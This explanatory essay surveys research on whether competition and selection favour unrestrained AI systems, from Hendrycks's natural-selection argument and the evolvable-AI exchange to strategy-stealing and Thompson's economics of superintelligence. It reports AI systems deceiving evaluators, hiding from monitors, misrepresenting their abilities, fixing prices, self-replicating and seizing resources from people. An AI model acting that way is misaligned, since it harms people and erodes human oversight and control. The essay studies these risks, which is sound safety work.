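When cheating spreads by example, existing agents change how they behave. Selection changes which agents exist, because somebody copies some of them and drops others. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, expects selection to favour AI systems that hold back less, at least towards people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues this at length, and in a later set of slides Hendrycks (2024) gives the argument in three steps:

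1. Evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in the development of AI.
3. Future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich set out Hendrycks's reasons for expecting selection to favour selfish AI systems, before rejecting that conclusion. Hendrycks thinks selection will shape AI because its development meets the usual conditions of variation, inheritance and some variants being copied more than others. Companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking. The link between selection and selfishness comes from biology, where altruism mostly depends on shared genes or returned favours. Hendrycks doubts that either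 would protect people from systems that outperform them at everything.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "selfish" in an unusual sense, for any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less interpretable successor is selfish, whatever it was trying to do. Restraint towards people also differs from restraint towards other agents. Sellers that fix prices hold back from competing with one another and harm their customers, while an agent that kills a rival's processes may be doing exactly what its user wants.

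### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. But so does dog breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". AI development fits the minimal sense, but his evidence for selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses and whatever leaves the most offspring spreads.

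Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls the reproduction of AI systems and what those controllers want. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI weapons for how well they kill. They accept part of Hendrycks's conclusion, that competition could well produce selfish and dominant AI systems if those systems went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision.

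They argue that competition between companies does not make selection blind. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. But aviation is a favourable case, because a crash kills the airline's own customers. An agent that hogs a shared cluster mostly harms other people's agents, so its user has little reason to switch to a more restrained one.

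A clever system might also work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already be selfish, so the objection assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. Their reply counts against the claim that selection creates selfish goals from nothing, but it doesn't rule out selection for misleading behaviour, which needs no selfish goal. If some systems happen to make their work look better than it is, and evaluators copy the systems that impress them, the misleading ones will spread.

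### The exchange over evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment, as it did in Tierra. According to the paper, selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception. Boudry replied in the same journal that AI is domesticated, and published a longer version of the reply online. Both sides agree that blind selection would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close AI is to it.

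Müller and colleagues think comparisons with farm animals are too reassuring. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, people bred animals for traits that did not affect how easily the animals could be controlled, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points to chess programs, which far outplay any grandmaster and are no harder to control than they used to be. This example shows that skill need not bring a desire to escape, but it is a poor guide to whether a skilled system could escape if it had a reason to. A chess program only picks moves, while an agent that finds flaws in software might find them in the software that confines it.

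Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about whether anyone is in charge of the selection. They point out that anybody can copy and modify a model with downloadable weights, and that platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but by many breeders, as with medieval crops. Because different breeders want different things, all AI should be less likely to evolve in the same dangerous direction. However, if every user wants a larger share of the same resource, thousands of independent breeders will push AI in the same direction.

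They also warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for the ability to evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue program are running and 10 of them are well hidden. Each scan deletes 90% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the hidden ones. After two scans, about 10 ordinary and 8 hidden copies are left. The hidden share has risen from 1% to 45%, but the total has fallen from 1,000 to 18. The number of hidden copies will rise over time only if it grows by more than about 11% between scans. Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe.

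In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding itself can go wrong. People can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, and tests easily miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected for outward traits for thousands of years. But a developer can release millions of copies of a model before anyone sees a rare failure, while a breeder's mistake affected only one litter at a time.

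Müller and colleagues also cite recent self-replication experiments, including the one by Air and colleagues, as a sign that the threat is near. Those experiments support their claims about copying more than their claims about evolution. In Air and colleagues' chain, every copy had the same weights, so there was little variation for selection to act on. The notes that Zhou and Freeman's small models left for later copies would add a little more. Müller and colleagues add that some AI development is moving closer to an ecosystem, citing the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry replies that which agents produce offspring still depends largely on coding tests chosen by people.

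With so much at stake, Müller and colleagues want to regulate before the evidence is conclusive. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. Yet he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents.

In *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (2026), Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject a different part of Hendrycks's argument. Biology offers some support for the claim in their title. The rabies virus, as the HUN-REN statement notes, manipulates its hosts without wanting anything, and a program that copies itself quickly can fill a machine whatever its goals are. This makes Boudry's point that today's systems lack drives of their own less reassuring. The HUN-REN statement also argues that AI and people draw on the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert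 some that people need, even if it were less intelligent than they are.

### When programs design their successors

People may keep control of copying but leave the design of new systems to AI. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this case. Each program m has a probability Q_nm of designing program n as its successor. That probability follows from how the program runs, so people cannot set it directly. They do set the program's fitness f_m, which is how much computing power its descendants get. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the amount of program n in the next generation is

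y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm · f_m · y_m(t)

A program may design a successor quite unlike itself, whereas biological mutations are mostly small, random and reversible. Harris therefore models the possible designs as a tree in which no line returns to an earlier program.

He first shows that fitness need not rise. If each program designs exactly one successor and each successor is worse than the last, fitness falls whatever people reward, because people can only choose among the designs that programs produce.

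In the long run, a line of programs succeeds according to what Harris calls its lineage exponent. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation, the exponent is roughly

(m₁ · m₂ · … · m_t)^(1/t), for large t

Suppose one line of AI systems alternates between growing 4-fold and not growing at all, while another grows 2.5-fold every generation. Both have an average growth factor of 2.5, but after six generations the first has grown 64-fold and the second about 244-fold. A system can therefore be fitter than its rival now and still lose out later because it designs poor successors.

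Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Under these assumptions, fitness converges on the highest value of any reachable program. For example, suppose a program with a fitness of 3 produces such copies 10% of the time, and all its other descendants have a fitness of 2. The exact copies are outnumbered nine to one at first, but they gain 50% on the others every generation and are in the majority after six generations.

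High fitness helps people only if it goes along with what they want. Harris shows that if usefulness is correlated with fitness and there is a limit to how harmful a system can be, usefulness settles at the level associated with maximum fitness. Without that limit, rare disasters can outweigh everything else. For example, if 999 of 1,000 systems with maximum fitness each have a value of 1 to people and the other has a value of −10,000, the average value is about −9.

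His result on deception is the most relevant to restraint. If a system's score is the sum of its real ability and whatever it gains by deceiving evaluators, selection increases both. A system that earns 10 points for ability and 3 for deception beats an honest one with the same ability. Taking from other agents can work the same way. If people reward systems for finishing jobs, a system that finishes more of them by seizing other agents' slots scores higher without adding to what people want overall.

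Harris provisionally recommends basing reproduction on objective tasks rather than human judgement. That would leave less room to deceive evaluators, but an objective measure such as the number of finished jobs would still reward an agent that takes its neighbours' slots. His model also leaves out communication and assumes that each program's fitness doesn't depend on which other programs are present. It therefore cannot represent unrestrained programs ruining a resource they all need.

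### Users who copy what works for others

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Richard Willis and his co-workers modelled selection by ordinary users. Their example is an online service with limited capacity that many people's assistants share. Programs collecting training data for language models have already overloaded some small code-hosting sites.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three games. Half of their instructions called for a collective attitude and half for a selfish one, with four wordings of each. Each model described a strategy in plain language and then turned it into a program, which produced 9,216 strategies. The programs played the games instead of the models, so the experiment could include groups of up to 256 agents. Each game lasted 20 rounds. Agents could not communicate and saw only how many had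 cooperated in the previous round.

- **Public goods:** each agent keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions double, and the whole group shares them equally.
- **Collective risk:** each agent keeps one unit or spends it on preventing a disaster. If at least half of the group pays, everyone gets two units.
- **Common pool:** each agent takes either half of its equal share of a stock or all of it, and what remains regrows. If everyone takes half, a full stock recovers completely. If everyone takes all of it, nothing is left.

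In all three games, one agent's choice matters less in a larger group, as these figures worked out from the rules show:

| | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: what a contributor gets back from its own unit | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Collective risk: chance that one contribution is decisive, if the others pay half the time | 37.5% | 10% |
| Common pool: stock after one round with a single heavy harvester | 84% | 99% |

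Conditional restraint also becomes harder, because an agent in a group of 64 will barely notice whether 63 or 64 agents cooperated. Yet many heavy harvesters together can destroy the pool. If a quarter of the group always takes its full share and the rest take half, the stock settles at about 44% of its maximum. If a third or more always take their full share, the stock has no sustainable level.

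To add selection, the researchers simulated 512 users who began with different models and attitudes. In each generation, every assistant played four games in randomly formed groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other user had done better. With groups of 64, the populations ended up mostly selfish, and their total payoffs were low.

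People controlled all the copying in this simulation, and presumably none of them wanted a poor outcome for everyone. Each user noticed what an assistant had earned but not the harm it had done to the others. Boudry could fairly call this domestication, but it still selected against restraint. Dividing the selection among many users did not protect the group either, because they were all selecting for the same thing.

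The simulation left out most of the protections that help restraint survive, such as reputations, penalties and exclusion. The agents were also selfish because they were instructed to be, so the result is about which instructions users would keep. The effect of the instructions varied by model. In all three games, Gemini's collective and selfish strategies differed less than any other model's. For both Claude and Gemini, the two kinds of strategy were much more alike in the common-pool game than in the other two, so asking these models to be collective made less difference where they shared a stock.

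### A market that selected for wrong answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, let a market select among 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents answered an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

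In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token an agent wrote cost one unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's system prompt by rewriting that of one of the five most profitable agents "with variation". In a neutral condition without money, two random agents were replaced each round, and the new agents received rewritten prompts from randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

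| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The starting agents lost money quickly in both markets. With fines, an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even, and one that was right 37% of the time lost about 215 units a round. With token charges, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. At the end, the average agent in the token market was still spending more than it earned, but it survived longer than rivals that wrote more.

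The prompts that survived in the market with fines told agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations, while those that survived in the market with token charges contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the agents at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

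Selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers, because Sonnet 4.6 needs to write out its working to do this kind of arithmetic reliably. The agents could not have been gaming the rules, since they didn't know about the payments, received no feedback and had no memory. The neutral condition suggests that rewriting alone may have made the prompts more careful, although its changes were not statistically significant. Accuracy in the token market moved in the opposite direction, so selection is the likely cause of the fall.

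Agents in the token market came to use about half as much computing as they had at the start, so selection favoured restraint in the one resource that cost them money. The experiment didn't test restraint towards rivals, because agents could not take anything from one another. It didn't test honesty either, because no agent was trying to mislead customers, even when a confident wrong answer served them badly.

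Pilgrim and colleagues describe two other studies that come closer to testing these traits. In one, by Ying and co-workers, agents bidding for contracts repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. In the other, by Vallinder and Hughes, agents played a game about giving to others. The more successful half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those running GPT-4o. The same rule for survival can therefore favour or weaken cooperation, depending on the strategies a model tends to produce.

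### Who selects, and on what measure

Hendrycks's argument is strongest when no one is choosing which systems spread. How far a feral system spreads depends on how many lasting copies it makes, so restraint helps it only if restraint leads to more of those copies. Regulators would need to recognise when a system is becoming feral. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole system around it.

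Where people do select among systems, the outcome depends on whether their measure includes harm to others. On the two-processor cluster, an incumbent that gives up a slot finishes one fewer job, and the newcomer finishes six more. If many users run incumbents on such clusters and copy whichever finishes the most jobs, they will copy the ones that keep every slot. A company that owns all the clusters could instead compare the total work done on each, and it would then copy the incumbents that share.

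## Whether a restrained system can keep pace by copying its rival's strategy

If selection works against systems that hold back, a system could compete as hard as its rivals now and hold back later, once nobody can displace it. In this approach, called strategy-stealing, a system copies whatever a rival does to gain resources but keeps its own goals. The term comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same method, since an extra mark never hurts a player. Both players would then be guaranteed to win, which is impossible.

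Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied the idea to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what people want) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a corresponding strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to use it for, as with money or computing power.

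The assumption supports an argument from symmetry by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose restrained systems hold 90% of all resources and an unrestrained rival holds 10%. The restrained systems can be treated as nine groups, each with the same resources as the rival. If every group can do whatever the rival does, and the total to be won is fixed, then the nine groups and the rival can each expect a tenth of it, so the restrained systems together can expect to keep their 90%.

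This argument applies to an agent's share of the harvest, not the amount it receives. Suppose five agents harvest the pool of 100 units, and four of them copy a greedy one that takes 30. Together they ask for 150 units and empty the pool in the first month. Each still gets a fifth of the harvest, but that is 20 units instead of 120.

A system that copies an unrestrained rival gives up its restraint while it does so, and differs from the rival only in how it plans to use the resources. Strategy-stealing is therefore better suited to a system that has different final goals than to one that objects to taking the resources.

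### Where copying falls short

A rival's strategy may be secret, or too subtle for people to follow. Christiano answers that an aligned system can run whatever search the rival used to find its strategy. He wants AI systems to be corrigible, meaning they accept correction and respect what their users want. Wei Dai, an early critic, argued in comments on Christiano's post that a corrigible system may have to go along with its user's mistakes, while an unaligned rival can exploit them.

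Christiano replied that a user's wish can be as broad as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. A broad wish makes the system more competitive, but it also leaves more for the system to decide and makes bad decisions harder for the user to notice.

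Aligning an AI may take more work for some goals than for others. A developer who wants an AI to do what people value has to convey something that people find hard to state or measure, and a rival that accepts any goal can skip that work. The disadvantage may continue after training. If AI is better at pursuing things that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profit, then people who want those things will gain an advantage over everyone else, even when all of them use equally powerful AI.

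People also want to use some resources now to eat, rest and look after one another, while an AI that cares only about the distant future can save everything. Christiano counts this as a one-time advantage for the AI. If those who hold 90% of resources save only half of that for the long run, they have 45 units to the AI's 10, so their share of long-run resources starts at 82% rather than 90%. Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value.

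Threats also break the symmetry. Suppose the rival can destroy half of what everyone owns, itself included, and demands 20 units in exchange for not doing so. The restrained systems would lose 45 units if it carried out the threat, so handing over the 20 looks better. One of the nine restrained groups could make the same threat, but most of the damage would fall on the other eight.

Finally, a restrained system will refuse some strategies. Refusing to lie seems to have been only a small disadvantage in El and Zou's sales tests, but refusing to endanger people could be a decisive one in a war. A rival that needs no food or air could release a pathogen without risk to itself, and people could not retaliate the same way. Christiano also worries about people who never try to compete and hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

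### How a growth penalty compounds

A restrained system that copies most of its rival's strategy may still grow a little more slowly. Suppose it starts with 90% of resources and the rival with 10%, and that restraint lowers its growth exponent by a fraction c. While the rival doubles n times, the restrained system doubles (1 − c)n times. They draw level when

9 · 2^((1 − c)n) = 2^n, which gives n = log₂(9)/c, or about 3.17/c

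| Growth penalty | Restrained share after the rival's 10th doubling | Rival's doublings until they are level | Rival's growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 317 | more than 10^95-fold |
| 5% | 86% | 63 | about 10^19-fold |
| 20% | 69% | 16 | 59,000-fold |
| 50% | 22% | 6 | 81-fold |

A 5% penalty hardly matters over a few doublings, but over 100 doublings it reduces the restrained share to 22%. The effect depends on the number of doublings rather than the number of years. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 1,500 years to double 63 times, while a population of programs that doubles every month takes just over five years.

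Growth also has a limit. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so energy use can double only about 44 times before it takes all of the Sun's output. If growth ended there, a system with a 5% penalty would still hold about 65% of resources, while one with a 20% penalty would hold about 1%. Crowding before then doesn't change these shares if it slows both systems in the same proportion.

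Restraint causes this compounding loss only if it keeps lowering the system's growth rate. If a restrained system gives up 5% of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, its share falls from 90% to 89.5% and stays there. A fixed commitment, such as protecting a set number of people, takes a smaller share of the system's resources as it grows. So a developer who wants restraint to last should care more about whether it keeps slowing growth than about how many resources it uses today.

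### Carlsmith's locusts

In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished several problems that people tend to conflate. One is that human labour cannot keep up with advanced AI. Carlsmith thinks this is true but not decisive, because people's values could still direct the AI's labour, much as parents can hire a guard stronger than they are to protect their children. Another is that making an AI pursue the right goals takes extra effort. Even if researchers eliminated that extra effort, the goals themselves could still be a handicap.

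Carlsmith also distinguishes wasting resources on a competition from losing it. In an arms race, both sides would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so a credible agreement would help them both. Such an agreement could work even between people and an AI that only wants paperclips, since neither wants to waste resources it could use later.

Copying a rival's strategy could not work against what Carlsmith calls locust-like value systems, which care only about growing and consuming as fast as possible. A system with such values might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A system that wants to use the galaxy cannot copy this strategy without destroying it, and has nothing to offer the rival in return for restraint. Carlsmith lists other handicaps that copying doesn't remove. For example, a system that stops to consider whether its strategy causes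 suffering might lose time to one that doesn't.

In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith conceded that the rival in this argument can be picked from all possible value systems, so it is easy to find one that wins. Real competition may never produce a pure locust, but it can cause problems without one. If systems that value resources for their own sake do slightly better, selection favours each small step towards a pure locust.

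All the remedies Carlsmith considers would prevent or limit competition. An authority could forbid anyone to create locust-like systems, or it could restrict reproduction, growth, technology, weapons and space settlement. Carlsmith finds these powers frightening, since they could lead to tyranny or stagnation, and doubts whether anyone has the foresight to use them well. But Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such control, at least over locust-like systems.

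The growth formula suggests that an authority would only have to keep unrestrained systems very small until growth ends. An unrestrained newcomer with a millionth of all resources needs about 400 doublings to overtake a restrained system with a 5% growth penalty, and about 100 if the penalty is 20%. Preventing every unrestrained system from existing would take far more intrusive powers.

### If defence is easier than attack

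A system that can defend its resources may not need to match a rival's growth. One reader of Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, in most respects. Distances there are so great that whoever reaches a resource first can defend it using a small fraction of it, while an attacker would have to send far more to take it. The reader concluded that letting locust-like systems compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

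That figure assumes that locusts take everything if attack is easier than defence, and nothing if defence is easier. The second assumption is too optimistic, because defence protects only what a system already holds, and it protects locusts too. If locusts reached half of the unclaimed resources first, they could keep them, and the expected loss would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100%, or 60%.

The same reader raised some exceptions. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack. The reader also gave about a 40% chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If it is possible, a system with very few resources could ruin everyone else's, however well they were defended.

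A comment in the discussion of *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* raises the possibility that attack may be so easy in some domains that nobody can defend against it. People would then have to block the technology, agree on mutual restraint or give a central authority the power to keep order. The comment also expresses doubt that rivals would settle open territory rather than fight over what others hold. Algae, for example, grow into contested water as well as the open water nearby.

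Computer networks offer mixed evidence. Hajime could cheaply keep Mirai off the devices it held, but only until their next restart.

### Hanson's frontier

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, left defence out and asked which colonists would get to new resources first. In this model, "seeds" land at oases, such as stars, and grow into colonies that send out more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. The average number of seeds from one colony that survive to reach the next oases is

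G = R/(C · A)

where R is what the colony can spend after growing for a while, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the journey.

If G is above 1 at the front of the wave, the colonists there are multiplying, and some could trade a little of that growth for speed. They could leave earlier with fewer seeds, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of everyone else. Their descendants would then form the new front and could do the same, until G falls to 1. At a stable front, each colony puts all it can into seeds, and on average only one seed survives. If one seed in a million survives the journey, a colony launches a million to gain one new oasis.

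Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the front instead of building anything lasting. A second, slower wave of less greedy colonists could use what the first one left, though at 79% of the first wave's speed it would reach only about half the volume.

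A small handicap is less serious in space colonisation than in exponential growth. The volume a coloniser can reach rises with the cube of its speed, so one that is 5% slower reaches 86% as much in the same time, and that proportion doesn't fall over time. This holds only if the two don't interfere with each other, because a faster coloniser could go round a slower one and take the space ahead of it.

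Hanson's result depends on selection having enough time and enough variety to work, and both conditions are open to doubt. A coloniser that wants happy lives rather than speed could still travel as fast as possible, and start using its oases only when few new ones remain. The instructions for this would add almost nothing to a probe's weight. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe also puts distant galaxies out of reach, which limits how long small differences in speed can add up.

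This patient strategy is strategy-stealing with a very long delay. It requires great self-control, and it fails if the race consumes most of the resources before anyone stops. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. If Carlsmith is right that nobody can bargain with locust-like systems, that coordination has to come before the systems are powerful enough to ignore it.

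### Whether values and competition come apart

A patient coloniser succeeds only if its distant descendants still want what it wanted, and Christiano's assumption needs something similar. Both work best if values and competition are decoupled, so that what a system ultimately wants makes no difference to how well it competes. One essayist gives at least a 30% chance that they never decouple, because a system that wants to pass on a goal has to check that each successor shares it, while a system content with any powerful successor can skip the checks and try riskier designs.

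If the checks make each generation take 5% longer, the careful system's exponential growth rate is about 4.8% below its rival's. A careful system that started with 90% of resources would then lose its majority after its rival had doubled about 67 times. The delay matters little if growth ends soon, but a great deal over a long series of redesigns.

The case for decoupling is strongest when systems grow by copying themselves. Software can compare copies and correct errors, and every copy in Air and colleagues' chain of self-replicating models had the same weights. A system could multiply this way with very little checking. But it could not improve much, and a rival that redesigned itself might overtake it.

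Today's AI models have no separate part that holds their goals. Some people expect future systems to have one, which they could keep unchanged while they improve everything else. Even then, a redesigned system might interpret the same stored goal differently, as two courts can read the same law in different ways.

A reckless system also puts its own goal at risk, because successors it doesn't check may pursue something else entirely. Its goal would then disappear along with its rival's. The essayist therefore expects competition to favour a moderate degree of loyalty, lowest where there is unclaimed territory or a new kind of design to exploit and higher where every resource already has an owner. But the reckless system's successors still take the careful system's share, whatever goals they pursue.

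If AI systems' values continue to affect how well they compete, people cannot safely let them compete freely and expect them to serve human values afterwards, because few of the winners would still have those values. A single world authority could end most of the competition, although factions within it might still compete.

### Superintelligences that limit their own predation

An unrestrained system might also hold back because taking everything would leave it poorer later. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) makes this argument about superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) that care nothing for people and are too strong to punish. In the paper's example, one of them needs zinc, which people produce. It can steal all the zinc or "skim" by taking only part. If it steals, people permanently move some of their production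 to the territory of a rival that takes less.

Let S be what the superintelligence gets by stealing, T what it gets in each period by skimming, and s what it can still take in each period once people have left. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a unit next period compared with a unit now. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

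δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

For example, if S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the superintelligence skims if δ is at least 60/90, or two thirds. Skimming also helps it against its rivals. After three periods, a superintelligence that skims and one that steals have each taken 120 units, and from then on the one that skims is ahead.

Thompson finds the same condition when there is only one superintelligence and people have nowhere to go. People who lose everything have little reason to produce more, so stealing still reduces what the superintelligence can take later. If it is patient enough, it would tax people, as a calculating dictator would, rather than steal from them.

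In Thompson's bleakest case, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing no more than they need to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing. The superintelligence can then get zinc only by paying in advance. It will do that if the later delivery, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as leaving people alone. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the superintelligence nor leave, and the superintelligence is short-sighted. Thompson is therefore wary of proposals to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals.

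Even a patient system prefers early gains if it can invest them. This applies to superintelligences, which Thompson expects to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. If a system can double its resources every period, then after four periods the one that stole has 870 units and the one that skimmed has 600, and the first stays ahead permanently. A unit now is worth two next period, so δ is effectively one half, below the threshold of two thirds. During fast growth, even a system that cares only about the distant future therefore has reason to take everything immediately.

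Rivals protect people by giving them somewhere to go, but they may also weaken that protection by seizing each other's territory. If a superintelligence with a δ of 0.95 has a 30% chance of losing its territory each period, its effective δ falls to 0.665, just below the threshold, and it steals. Rivals might instead agree not to compete for people, which Thompson acknowledges would leave people unable to escape. Such an agreement is plausible, since the sellers in Anthropic's test fixed prices. Even without one, people gain by moving only if they can take their production with them and some rival takes less.

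The most doubtful assumption is that people's output stays valuable. Suppose the superintelligence could seize the mines, run them with machines and earn 50 units a period. Stealing would then beat the 40 units from skimming, however patient the superintelligence was. Thompson replies that, because of comparative advantage, the superintelligence may have better uses for its time even if it mines zinc better than people do. People could then still do useful work, but that work might not be worth more than the land and energy they need to live, which the superintelligence could put to other uses.
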